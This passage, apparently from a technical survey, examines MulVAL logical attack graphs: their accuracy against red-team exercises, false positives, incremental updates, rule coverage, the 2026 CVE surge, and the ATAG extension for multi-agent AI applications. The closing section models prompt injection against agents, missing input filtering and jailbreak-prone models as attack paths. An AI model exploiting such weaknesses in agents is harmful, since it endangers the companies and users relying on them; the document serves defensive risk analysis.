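Agiollo and colleagues then tried this on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded network traffic that contains attacks and the ordinary activity of 25 simulated users. They first built a graph from all the known vulnerabilities in the services on the network, which had 11,842 attack paths and took 32.23 seconds to compute. They built a second graph from vulnerabilities named in a public set of detection rules, using only alerts that matched attacks in the recording. It had 360 paths and took 0.37 seconds.

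Agiollo and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of the vulnerabilities they analysed were relevant. Many of the others, they report, could not be exploited or affected only local services with no impact on the wider network. The figure comes from a single artificial data set and depends heavily on which attacks the recording contained. The smaller graph shows how attackers have used the network's flaws so far. To see what an intruder could do next, an administrator also needs to know about the flaws that have not yet caused an alert. Local flaws can matter too. In Sheyner and Wing's example, the intruder needed one to get root access on the database machine.

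In the same study, Agiollo and colleagues used attack graphs to improve detection. For each network packet, they included in the detector's input whether the graph contained an attack path between the sender and the receiver. This improved accuracy by more than 1 percent, even when they had added random false paths to the graph. In another experiment, they cancelled any alarm about traffic between two machines that no attack path connected. This reduced false alarms, but it could also cancel a real alarm if the graph lacked the path the intruder took. A graph built only from past alerts is more likely to have such gaps. They present the work as a demonstration and leave a full evaluation for later.

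### Tests with AI agents

None of these tests includes a large population of AI agents. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) built MulVAL graphs to guide an agent that looks for flaws in websites. The agent was meant to read the graph and was not part of it. Their 54 test cases were small web security exercises. The median total time was 24.9 seconds, and the median for MulVAL's reasoning was 2.7 seconds.

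*ATAG* (2025) includes agents in the graph, using new MulVAL rules for multi-agent applications. It tests the method on a trip planner with three agents and an email responder with five, and leaves larger systems to future work.

Their rules also change the calculation behind the N² bound. One rule for data leaks connects three agents: the one that sends the data out and two others that pass information to it. By the counting argument that Ou and colleagues used for machines, A agents could require up to A³ combinations. If 100 agents could all pass information to one another, this rule could require a million combinations, compared with 10,000 for a rule that connects two agents. The growth is still far slower than exponential, and a company could reduce the number of combinations by limiting which agents can communicate.

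Listing the paths could cause more trouble. To rank attacks by risk, *ATAG* finds every path and copies the path so far for each way it can continue. With three or five agents there is little to copy, but if hundreds of agents could delegate work to one another, the number of paths could grow exponentially even though the graph did not.

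## How often the graph is wrong

A program can build an attack graph of thousands of machines in minutes, but the graph can be wrong in two ways. It can rule out a compromise that is possible (a false negative) or include one that isn't (a false positive). One successful attack that the graph ruled out proves a false negative. False positives are harder to count, partly because people use the term for four different things.

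### Four things called a false positive

In the three-machine example, if the scanner reports a flaw in `mountd` on the file server that an update has already removed, the input contains a false fact. Every path that needs this fact is then false too. Many scanners read a program's name and version from its banner text, then look for known flaws in that version. *HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) notes that this method produces many false findings when the version is unclear.

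The flaw may also be real but useless to an attacker on that machine. MulVAL's graph can be wrong in this way even when its facts are correct, because its rule for remote exploits has no condition for the defences that an operating system puts around a program, such as loading it at unpredictable memory addresses. Sammartino and Pasquini describe a memory flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 that is trivial to exploit without these defences, but that hardly anyone could exploit in a program that has them.

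Some people also count a working path as a false positive if no attacker took it. For example, if an intruder reaches the workstation through file sharing without using `mountd`, nothing in the intruder's log will match the graph's `mountd` route, even if that route was open.

The term can also cover a path that is irrelevant to the task. For example, a path that only crashes the web server doesn't help an administrator protect a document on the workstation. Researchers who test a graph on a security puzzle with a known solution may also count every path that doesn't contribute to that solution as noise.

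Wrong scanner findings and overly broad rules are errors, but untried or irrelevant paths may still be correct. A study that counts those paths as errors can make a graph look less accurate than it is.

### Two teams, 48 hours and 199 machines

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared the predictions of MulVAL, an attack graph tool, with what human attackers achieved in an exercise in November 2012. As far as Sommestad and Sandström knew, nobody had tested such a tool against observed attacks before. In the closest earlier work they found, researchers had run MulVAL several times on seven servers and explained changes in its output by changes in the servers. That shows the tool responds sensibly to its input, but not that its predictions come true.

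The exercise used more than a thousand virtual machines. Sommestad and Sandström monitored 199 of them, which belonged to eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had only a few computers, and others had several network segments separated by firewalls. The machines ran various versions of Windows and Linux with ordinary office and server software. The organisers used outdated software to give the attackers enough to do, and some machines had gone a decade without updates. Scripts simulated office workers, based on records of what 17 real people had done on their computers. The simulated workers clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

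One team consisted of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other of security specialists from the Swedish armed forces. They had 48 hours, with no scheduled breaks, to find secret keys hidden in the eight networks. Both teams used only public tools and publicly known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines. Half of the attackers had their screens recorded, and the recordings closely matched the logs, except for some failed attempts that the attackers hadn't logged.

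Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL the flaws found by Nexpose, a commercial scanner they ran repeatedly on the machines under controlled conditions. They took the connections from the firewall settings and most other facts from the files used to set up the machines. They marked machines with scripted workers as having `incompetent` users, MulVAL's label for careless people. A search of the resulting graph to a depth of 60 steps found 495,360 paths.

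The table compares MulVAL's predictions with the results. "Root" includes the equivalent level of control on Windows.

| MulVAL's prediction | Teams got root | Teams did not get root | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Root access impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

The teams took over 6 of the 80 machines that MulVAL had marked as open to compromise (7.5 percent) and 34 of the 119 that it had ruled out (29 percent). The machines it had ruled out were therefore almost four times as likely to be taken over as the ones it had marked. Of the 40 machines that the teams took over, MulVAL had predicted 6, or 15 percent.

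The predictions matched the outcome for 91 of the 199 machines, or 46 percent. Predicting that no machine would be compromised would have been right for 159 of them, or 80 percent.

Three of the 34 misses are less clear-cut, because MulVAL marked the machines as reachable but none of its paths to them included the flaw that the attackers used. Even if these three counted as correct predictions, the teams would have taken over a smaller share of the machines that MulVAL had marked as open (9 of 83, or 11 percent) than of those it had ruled out (31 of 116, or 27 percent).

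### Tracing the 34 misses

The teams took over all 34 machines through seven flaws that Nexpose had not reported. One of them, the Windows flaw CVE-2008-4250, gave them 24 machines, even though it had been public for about four years.

Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws to the input by hand and ran the analysis again. This turned 7 of the 34 misses into correct predictions, so MulVAL was now right about 13 of the 40 compromised machines. For the other 27, it now found that an attacker could run code on the machine, but not as root.

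That limit came from how MulVAL assigned privileges. Under MulVAL's 2006 rule, the attacker gets the vulnerable program's account, which may be root. In the Swedish test, MulVAL labelled every remote exploit as giving access to `someUser`, an unspecified account with lower privileges. Only exploits that required access to the machine gave root. Yet all seven missed flaws can give an attacker full control straight away. The US vulnerability database rates six of them as having full impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

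The same problem affected the 13 correct predictions. In each, MulVAL's path included an extra step, in which the attacker either used another attack to get from `someUser` to root or reused a root account obtained elsewhere. The real attackers had not needed this step, so none of the 13 paths fully matched what they did.

Sommestad and Sandström report in their results that MulVAL predicted all 40 compromises once they also corrected the privileges, although they write in their conclusion that one machine was still missing. Either way, errors in the list of flaws and in the privileges, rather than faults in the logic engine, explain nearly all the misses.

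This is more reassuring about the engine than about the method as a whole. Sommestad and Sandström knew which flaws to add because the attackers had already used them, but an administrator who runs the analysis before an attack doesn't know which flaws the scanner has missed.

Finding more of the real attacks can also produce more false alarms. Sommestad and Sandström tried a looser standard that counted a machine as open to compromise if an attacker could run code on it with any privileges. With the missing flaws added, MulVAL predicted all 40 compromises, but it also marked the vast majority of machines the teams had not taken over. If it had marked all 199 machines, 20 percent of its positive predictions would have been correct, no better than choosing machines at random. The paper does not give the number of false alarms after the correction to root privileges.

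MulVAL still missed 27 of the 40 compromises after Sommestad and Sandström had filled the gaps in the Nexpose scan, so they only partly agree with the objection that this was mainly a test of Nexpose. They also consider the scanner part of the method, because supporters of attack graphs have long argued that the tools are practical because scanners can supply their input automatically.

Another scanner would probably not have helped much. A 2011 evaluation that Sommestad worked on found that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network. Based on that, he and Sandström expected no significant difference in accuracy if they had used Nessus, the scanner that MulVAL's makers support. The outdated machines don't explain the poor result either, because their flaws were well known and should have been easier for the scanner to detect.

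### Possible attacks and likely attacks

A more basic objection is that an attack graph shows which attacks are possible, not how likely they are to work. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts belongs in the graph, even if two teams fail to carry it out in 48 hours. By this argument, the test does not show whether MulVAL was wrong about the 74 machines that it marked as open and the teams did not take over.

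Sommestad and Sandström reply that the argument does not explain why the teams took over 34 machines that MulVAL had ruled out. They also doubt that MulVAL shows everything that is possible. A remote exploit can give root access, so a tool designed for the worst case would have treated it as doing so. Finally, they argue that even if a graph shows only possible attacks, attackers should do better against the machines it includes than against those it excludes, and in this test they did worse.

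Their answer is convincing about the 34 misses, but it does not settle how many of the 74 were errors, and they do not claim it does. The teams' failure shows that these machines were harder to take over than the 40 they took over, but not that a takeover was impossible. In some cases the attackers scanned a machine and found no attack worth trying. When they did attack, they typically guessed passwords for remote logins, sent harmful email attachments or went after flaws in web applications. They rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths, so the exercise left most of those predictions untested.

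The number of machines an attack takes over also depends heavily on the attacker. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran four automated attack programs against identical copies of a 56-machine network. In each run, a program started with access to one machine and had six hours to take over the other 55. Over 283 runs, Lore took over 53 of them on average, Caldera took over 4, and Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit took over none.

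If an attack graph had marked all 55 machines as open to compromise, it would have had about two false positives when checked against Lore's results and 55 when checked against Deep Exploit's. Holm and Helgeson work at the agency that developed Lore, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones Lore had encountered before, so its lead over Deep Exploit might be smaller on other networks. The results still show why a failure to take over a machine is weak evidence of an error in the graph.

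Trying an attack gives better evidence of how likely it is to succeed than a general severity score does. Sammartino and Pasquini built software that runs a known exploit against a program on a company's own machine or a copy of it. It restores the machine to its earlier state before each attempt and records how often the exploit succeeds. They use the results to correct the probabilities in a risk model that otherwise relies on general severity scores.

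In a model network of five machines, the corrections lowered the estimated chance of an attacker reaching the target by 38.2 percent where defences blocked the exploit, and raised it by 132.4 percent where the severity score had understated the danger of a flaw. Defences against memory attacks, for example, don't stop an attacker who can trick a program into running commands. Tests like these can show that a rule is too broad for a particular machine. They work only for known flaws with a ready exploit, so they would not make up for flaws that a scanner misses.

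### Rules from language models, tested on 54 puzzles

Stevanovic and Wachter tested newer scanners and rules on 54 web security puzzles from CyBench, a collection used to evaluate AI systems. A player solves each puzzle by exploiting flaws in a website to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers tested the graphs but not how well an AI agent performed with them.

The researchers used three scanners. Trivy looks for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, Semgrep searches the source code for risky patterns, and Nmap finds programs that accept network connections. Software translated the findings into facts for MulVAL. The researchers also used two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, to turn descriptions of attacks into Datalog rules. One layer of rules covers general techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and a second connects these techniques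 to evidence the scanners can find. People checked whether the web-related rules made sense, but no one formally validated the rules.

Nine out of ten puzzles took at most 73.9 seconds, excluding the time to start the test environment, so speed was not a problem. Scanning and producing the facts took a median of 12.4 seconds, several times as long as MulVAL's reasoning. Nmap was particularly slow because it runs many checks to identify each program's version.

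All 54 graphs contained at least one path to the attacker's goal. To find out whether the paths were relevant, Stevanovic and Wachter labelled each puzzle with the types of flaw needed to solve it, based on its source code and published solutions. They then looked for these types in the paths. The graphs covered all the required types in 28 puzzles, half of them in 2, and none in the remaining 24. Mean coverage was therefore

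(28 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 24 × 0) / 54 = 53.7 percent.

In those 24 puzzles, every path to the goal bypassed the flaws that the known solution depends on. Some of these paths might be solutions the designers didn't intend, but nobody tried them. A graph can reach the goal through overly broad rules or wrong findings, so reaching it is a poor test of accuracy.

The graphs missed cross-site scripting most often, in six puzzles. This type of flaw lets an attacker get a website to run harmful code in another visitor's browser. The graphs also missed ways around a login in four puzzles and ways to read files outside the permitted folder in three. Four puzzles required two types of flaw each, and the graphs covered both types in only one of them.

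On average, 83.9 percent of the paths in a graph contained none of the required types of flaw. Stevanovic and Wachter call these noise paths. A path counts as noise because it doesn't match the known solution, whether or not the attack would work, so the figure isn't a false-positive rate. The researchers warn that removing all noise paths could prevent an agent from finding another successful attack.

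The noise figure is also calculated differently from a false-positive rate, which is normally the share of truly negative cases that a test wrongly marks as positive. If all 159 machines that the Swedish teams failed to take over had really been secure, MulVAL's false-positive rate would have been 74 out of 159, or 47 percent. The noise figure is a share of the paths that MulVAL generated, so it is more like the share of positive predictions that did not come true in the Swedish test, which was 74 out of 80, or 92.5 percent. That comparison is still loose because the Swedish test counted machines, not paths, and a single irrelevant fact can occur in many paths and raise the noise figure each time.

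The noise figure also partly repeats the coverage result. If a graph covers none of the required flaws, all of its paths are noise by definition, so each of the 24 puzzles with no coverage counts as 100 percent in the average. Since the overall mean is 83.9 percent, the mean for the other 30 puzzles must be about 71 percent. An agent would still have a lot of noise to sort through, and Stevanovic and Wachter conclude that the graphs are not yet reliable enough to guide an agent on their own.

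Stevanovic and Wachter don't identify where the errors came from and leave that analysis for later. A scanner may have missed a flaw, or the software may have translated a finding incorrectly. The rules may have failed to cover an attack or allowed too many others. Sommestad and Sandström could separate some of these causes because they corrected the input one step at a time.

### Few other tests against real attacks

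Researchers have written a lot about MulVAL but have seldom compared its predictions with attacks. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* found 938 academic publications that mention the tool, including 38 that extend it. Besides the Swedish test, the closest comparison with observed attacks is in *Hierarchical Modeling of Cyber Assets in Kill Chain Attack Graphs*, by Sadlek, Husák and Čeleda. They used data from an exercise in which six teams defended identical networks against attackers. They identified 13 possible goals from the attacks and checked how many appeared in a graph for each team's network.

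The graphs for four of the six teams each contained 4 of the 13 goals, one contained 5, and one contained only 1. In total, they contained 22 out of a possible 78, or 28 percent. Sadlek and colleagues explain that their rules covered only some attack techniques and that they used a limited number of vulnerabilities. They suspect that the team with the lowest result had not generated enough data about its network.

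The way Sadlek and colleagues collected facts may have contributed to the misses. They used recorded traffic to work out which connections the firewalls allowed and treated all others as blocked, so the graph would omit any open connection that nobody used during the recording. MulVAL assumes by default that traffic flows freely, which is more likely to produce false positives. Sadlek and colleagues did not measure false positives. Their graphs contained between about 1,700 and 164,400 paths per network, and the paper does not report how many would have worked.

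*Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) also used attacks from an exercise, but it tested severity scores rather than attack graphs. It checked 18 ways of combining the scores against the time each of 34 successful attacks took. The scores alone did not accurately reflect how long it took to compromise a system.

Other researchers check whether their rules can reconstruct an attack that has already happened. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used language models to extract Datalog-style rules from 20 reports on past attacks. From these rules, a logic engine derived the attacker's goal in 19 of the 20 cases. However, the rules for each attack came from the report on that same attack, and the program repaired missing links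 between steps before the final analysis. The result therefore shows that the extracted steps fit together, but not that the rules could predict an attack on another network.

*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* likewise reconstructs a known attack, which spread through the software of the company 3CX. The paper acknowledges that, in the worst case, everything on the paths could be a false positive, but says investigators would still have to examine only a fraction of the company's systems. That is a fair defence if the only harm is wasted effort, but it doesn't help if the real attack uses a system missing from the graph.

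Expert opinion is another substitute for observed attacks. In *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018), five IT experts with inside knowledge of the system reviewed six predicted attack paths and broadly agreed with the method's ratings. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis on a related modelling tool, used an expert inside the organisation to grade attack paths by how probable they seemed. The tool's paths scored as well as those drawn up by human experts.

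Experts can recognise an implausible path, but they may miss the same flaws as the tool. The five experts in the 2018 study had access to the database of machines and vulnerabilities, so they could easily have overlooked a flaw that was missing from it. In the Swedish test, all 34 compromises that MulVAL failed to predict resulted from such missing flaws.

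## Keeping the graph current as the network changes

An attack graph describes a network as it was when somebody collected the facts. If an administrator later opens a port on the firewall or installs a patch, the graph may leave out a new attack or show one that no longer works. A change may require new facts, new rules or even new predicates, and different people have to supply each.

### Who supplies the changes

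Facts change most often, whenever somebody adds a machine, edits a firewall rule, installs a patch or opens an account. Scanners and scripts pick up many of these changes the next time they run. In the original MulVAL, the administrator has to manually enter changes to accounts and to the location of sensitive data. Maintainers of public vulnerability databases supply the facts about what an attacker gains from each new flaw.

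A new attack technique may need a new interaction rule. A specialist who understands the attack has to write the rule, but only once, because it works for every company. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* says the rules "rarely change" compared with CVEs or network settings.

New predicates take the most work. Somebody has to define the predicate and write the rules that use it, and each company then needs a way to collect the matching facts from its machines. For example, the survey describes a rule under which a program has the same flaw as any library it depends on, and this rule needs the predicate `dependsOn(Host, Program, Library)`.

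### Adding and deleting facts

The simplest way to handle a changed fact is to recompute the whole graph. This repeats a lot of work, since a single patch usually leaves most of the conclusions unchanged. Saha's 2008 extension of MulVAL therefore includes a method for updating an existing graph, which treats a changed fact as a deletion followed by an addition.

If the rules contain no "not", a new fact cannot make an old conclusion false, so the program only has to find derivations in which at least one condition is newly true. For a rule with three conditions, it evaluates three versions, each requiring a different condition to be new. Any new conclusions may satisfy conditions in other rules, so the program then checks those rules too.

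Deleting a fact is logically harder because a conclusion drawn from it may also follow from other facts. In the three-machine example, the attacker can change the shared folder through either `mountd` or file sharing. A program that deleted everything it had derived from the `mountd` flaw would wrongly delete the conclusion that the attacker can control the workstation.

Keeping every conclusion that still has a derivation would also be wrong, because derivations can be circular, as in the Trojan-horse loop between root access and the ability to change files. Suppose the attacker first got root through a flaw that the administrator has now patched. The two conclusions can still be derived from each other, so both would stay in the graph even though the attacker no longer has a way in.

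Saha avoids this by recording the length of each derivation. Facts have length 0, and for anything the engine derives,

length of a derivation = 1 + the greatest length among the statements it uses.

The engine gives each conclusion the length of the first derivation it finds. If root access has length *r*, changing the files has length *r* + 1, and the Trojan-horse derivation that leads back to root has length *r* + 2. A circular derivation always has a greater length than the conclusion it leads back to.

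When somebody deletes a fact, the program marks every derivation that used it. It marks a conclusion for deletion once it has marked all of that conclusion's derivations, ignoring any longer than the conclusion itself. It then marks the derivations that depend on that conclusion, and so on. In the Trojan-horse example, it marks root access, then the ability to change files, then the derivation that leads back to root, so the circle disappears.

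A long derivation is not always circular, so the program makes a second pass to restore anything it should not have marked. In the three-machine example, the derivation through file sharing has length 3 and the one through `mountd` has length 5. Suppose the engine found the shorter one first, and the administrator then blocks file sharing. Because the program ignores the longer derivation on its first pass, it marks the attacker's ability to change the folder and then control of the workstation. On the second pass, it finds that the `mountd` derivation is still valid and restores both conclusions.

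Rules that contain "not" can reverse the effect of a change. For example, adding a permission to the company's policy may mean removing a policy violation from the graph. When a change passes through a "not", Saha's program treats an addition as a possible deletion and a deletion as a possible addition.

### What updating saves

Saha measured update time as a percentage of the time needed to recompute the whole graph. The networks were simulated, and the test of adding a machine started with 200 machines.

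| Network layout | Add one machine | Delete one machine | Add 100 connections | Delete 100 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9.1% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Several connected groups | 23.6% | 0.7% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Ring | 40.0% | 0.1% | 73.2% | 0.3% |
| Star | 60.0% | 0.1% | 53.4% | 0.5% |
| Tree | 60.3% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 0.3% |

Deletion is harder to get right than addition, but it was far faster because the program only follows stored links between conclusions and their derivations, whereas adding a fact requires it to evaluate rules again. Even on fully connected networks, which take the longest to compute from scratch, additions took less than a tenth of that time.

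Fast deletion lets an administrator try out a repair by removing a flaw or a connection from the graph and seeing which attacks remain before changing the real network. In another test, Saha added to the database a new vulnerability that no program on the network had. The update took almost no time because none of the existing conclusions depended on the new entry.

Saha left testing on a real company's network to future work, and the timings exclude the time needed to collect the changed facts. Collection time can matter more than the speed of the update. In Lippmann and colleagues' simulation with 2,000 firewall rules, nearly all the time went into finding which machines could connect. Saha's method would save little time there unless the program could also update the connections without recomputing them all.

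### Rules for new kinds of system

The MulVAL survey covers publications up to 2021. Of the 38 that extended MulVAL, 21 defined new attack rules. The survey's totals, including the original rules, are 257 attack rules and 92 environment rules. Environment rules describe a system's configuration, its flaws or the company's policy. The table shows the original rules and some of the areas that researchers added.

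| Area | Years | Environment rules | Attack rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MulVAL | 2005 | 35 | 26 |
| Access control in Windows | 2006–2007 | 26 | 13 |
| Cloud computing | 2014–2019 | 14 | 11 |
| Communication protocols and modern company networks | 2020 | 0 | 60 |
| Networked 3D printers | 2020 | 10 | 54 |
| Machine-learning systems | 2021 | 0 | 53 |

The last three rows each come from one paper and together contain about two thirds of all the attack rules. The rule base therefore grew unevenly, with a lot of detail about the systems that a few groups happened to study.

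The survey compared the rules with the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to see what was missing. A technique counted as covered if the rules could express at least one way of carrying it out. Even by this generous standard, the rules covered only 42 of 205 techniques, or 20 percent. Coverage was best for getting into a network (5 of 9 techniques) and for stealing passwords and other credentials (7 of 14). The rules covered none of the techniques for reconnaissance, preparing the attacker's own resources, or communicating with machines the attacker already controls.

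Some of these gaps matter less than others. The rules covered only 3 of the 37 techniques for evading defences, but alarms cannot stop an attack in MulVAL's graphs, so a rule for avoiding alarms would often make no difference. The covered techniques were also more popular than average, accounting for 34 percent of the recorded cases in which a known group of attackers used a particular technique. The survey still concludes that MulVAL "cannot be considered a reliable risk assessment tool yet".

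The score does not count the rules about attacks on machine-learning systems, because ATT&CK did not yet include those attacks. This is a weakness in the comparison, since a company that runs such systems could need those rules more than many of the missing techniques.

### Why extensions are hard to combine

A company that wants the widest coverage might load all the published rules at once. According to the survey, the main obstacle is that the extensions have no standard terminology. In some papers `User` means an account on a machine, and in others it means a person. If a program combined these rules without translating them, it could treat an employee and one of that employee's accounts as the same thing. The graph could then show an attacker having more or less access than they really would.

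Even predicates with the same meaning may not match. Ou and colleagues use the name `networkService` for what Saha's paper calls `networkSvcInfo`. The predicate `vulExists` has five arguments in the 2006 MulVAL rule for remote exploits but three in one of the survey's examples. Datalog treats these as different predicates, so a rule that requires one form will not use a fact written in the other. An attack can then be missing from the graph even though both the rule and the fact are correct.

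The survey also found duplicate rules, some with different names or with their parameters in a different order. If two rules describe the same attack, the graph can contain two derivations where there should be one. This increases the number of paths but doesn't change whether the attacker can reach the goal. The full list of rules has been published, and the duplicates were to be removed in later work.

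Automation could speed up rule writing. The survey lists programs that generate rules from written descriptions of vulnerabilities, and researchers have since used language models for similar work. But more rules won't solve the terminology problem unless they all use the same predicates in the same way.

### More disclosures in autumn 2026

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Counts differ slightly by source. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) gives 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU, which counted 48,150 in all of 2025. The monthly number rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google data cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026). In September, experts projected only 96,000 for the whole year.

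AI appears to be the main cause. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. No single AI company accounts for it. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 of the year's CVEs by November 9, about 0.5 percent, and KIberblick attributes the rest to many researchers and companies that search code with AI tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that AI was changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find.

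Half of the flaws found with AI let an attacker run code remotely, according to the Google study reported in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). These flaws matter especially in an attack graph because each one can give an intruder another machine from which to continue the attack.

Most of the new flaws will never affect a given company, because it does not run the software. Attackers also exploit only a small share of them, which VulnCheck put at a stable 1.4 percent or so. But if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google's count of exploited flaws is much lower, though it also rose. It found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

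Repairs also change the facts. Hendrix and Faler report that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. After a machine is patched, the graph will still contain the flaw until a scanner confirms the patch.

### From disclosure to detection

A public CVE entry cannot be used to update the graph until a program can identify which of the company's machines have the flaw. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) examines this delay in tools that check a company's cloud systems. The tools' detection rules identify which machines have a flaw, so they correspond to the scanner that supplies MulVAL's `vulExists` facts, not to MulVAL's interaction rules.

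When a flaw depends only on the software version, the makers of these tools typically release a detection rule within hours if the flaw is urgent and within days if it is routine. If the flaw also depends on settings, an engineer usually has to read the entry and write the rule, which typically takes several business days. Pathak bases these estimates on product documents and common practice, not on measurements.

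Attackers can move just as quickly. In February, a flaw that an AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's software became public. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. A graph rebuilt weekly might not have included the flaw until all six groups had used it.

Pathak proposes generating the detection rules inside the company's own system. The program creates a rule when the public catalogue contains a flaw and the company has something the flaw could affect, and removes the rule when either condition no longer holds. In an environment with little variety, this eliminated up to 95.1 percent of the rules. It reduced the work of checking which rules applied after each change by a factor of 12.8 on synthetic data and 340 on a snapshot of the real catalogue. The company's systems were simulated in both cases. Once new information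 had arrived, detection took tens of microseconds and did not depend on the next scheduled scan.

These savings do not shorten the wait for new catalogue entries. Pathak's program needs machine-readable entries that list the affected software and settings. MulVAL also depends on the vulnerability database run by NIST, the US standards institute, for data on what an attacker gains from each flaw. NIST's staff add such details to CVE entries by hand, and since early 2024 they have been unable to clear a backlog.

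NIST's Harold Booth said at a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. NIST decided to move all backlogged entries from before March 1, 2026 in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) into the category "Not Scheduled". New flaws outside its priority criteria are still listed in the database but go into the same category, although users can ask for details by email, SecurityWeek reports. Unless the details come from another source, a scanner may find such a flaw on a machine without MulVAL's rules deriving anything from it.

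### Graphs built from live alerts

Even an up-to-date graph of this kind shows only the attacks that the current configuration allows. If an intruder takes over the web server and the administrator then patches it, the updated graph will no longer show the attack, even though the intruder may still be on the machine. Alert-driven graphs show what intruders have already done. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (Băbălău and Nadeem, 2024) extends SAGE, a program that builds such graphs from intrusion alerts without a network map or vulnerability list.

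SAGE groups the alerts between each pair of network addresses into actions, each with a time, an attack stage and a targeted service. It puts the actions in order and learns which sequences tend to lead to serious alerts. From this it draws a graph for each goal attackers have reached on a machine. The original program worked only on past data and left out attacks still in progress. Băbălău and Nadeem run the process again whenever new alerts arrive and add a forecast of the attacker's next action.

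The program forecasts the next action by finding earlier sequences that match the actions so far. If several match, it adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the same next action. In one example, two sequences match, and the program gives their next actions probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. On three sets of alerts, two from a commercial security centre and one from a student competition, the best version's top three choices included the correct next action 67.27 percent of the time on average. Six security analysts who tried the graphs indicated that the forecasts helped them decide which incidents to deal with first.

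This method avoids much of the work of collecting facts, but if an administrator opens a new route into the network, the graph will not include it until somebody uses it and triggers an alert. People still have to maintain the detection software and the table that assigns each type of alert to a stage of attack. A company could use an alert-driven graph to follow an intruder and a logical attack graph to find routes that nobody has tried yet.

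### What changes when a company runs agents

Agents add several things that can change without anyone installing a machine or editing a firewall rule. For example, if a company gives an agent a new tool, the graph needs new facts about what the agent can do. If the existing rules can't describe that type of tool, somebody also has to write new predicates and rules.

Replacing an agent's model can make the agent easier or harder to deceive, even if its tools and permissions stay the same, so an attack success rate measured on the old model may no longer apply. *ATAG* proposes a public database of model weaknesses, which would provide the kind of information that CVE entries provide for ordinary software. Changes to an agent's standing instructions can also affect how it responds to an attack, and a scanner that checks software versions and open ports would not detect them.

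A permission may last only for a single task, in which case it must be added to the graph and deleted soon afterwards. Saha's tests did not include temporary permissions, but they measured adding and deleting single network connections. Adding one took 8 percent of the full computing time on a fully connected network and 68.6 percent on a ring, while deleting one took less than half a percent on either. If temporary permissions behave similarly, adding them will take up nearly all the computing time needed to keep up with them.

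Updating the graph on a schedule would take less work, but it could miss short-lived permissions. If an agent has access to a folder for ten minutes and the company updates its graph every hour, the graph may never include that access. An intruder who controls the agent during those ten minutes could still copy the files and would keep the copies after the permission is removed.

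## Describing an AI agent application in the graph

MulVAL's original rules cannot express that one AI agent passes text to another, or that a language model may obey an instruction hidden in what it reads. *ATAG* adds facts and rules for both. Parth Gandhi, David Tayouri and five colleagues at Ben-Gurion University released it as a preprint in June 2025 and published the conference version (ACM Asia CCS) in June 2026. The two abstracts differ only in the number of applications they mention, which is two in the preprint and three in the conference version. The preprint's applications are a trip planner and an email responder, which both use the agent framework crewAI and run all their agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

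The method has four modules. An agent modeler describes the application as facts. A vulnerability mapper looks up the agents' language models in a database of known weaknesses and adds a fact for each weakness that applies. A graph generator runs MulVAL on all these facts with a new set of interaction rules. An analyser then lists the attack paths and gives each a risk score.

### Facts about agents

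The table shows one fact of each kind from the two applications. An underscore stands for any value.

| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent(citySelection)` | The city selection agent takes the application's input |
| `outputAgent(itineraryGeneration, 'text')` | The itinerary agent delivers the result as text |
| `hacl(citySelection, travelResearch, 'json', 'output2Input')` | The city selection agent passes its output directly to the research agent |
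| `dataFlow(categorizer, drafter, 'json', 'output2Input')` | Data from the categorising agent reaches the drafting agent indirectly |
| `externalInteraction(travelResearch, 'internet', _, 'text')` | The research agent can reach the internet |
| `llmEngine(travelResearch, 'GPT4o-mini')` | The research agent runs on GPT-4o-mini |
| `missingGuardrail(citySelection, 'inputSanitization')` | Nothing filters harmful instructions out of the city selection agent's input |
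| `vulExists('GPT4o-mini', 'Malicious_Link_Injection', 'LLM_Jailbreak', 'I', _)` | GPT-4o-mini has a known weakness to injected links, which can corrupt its output |

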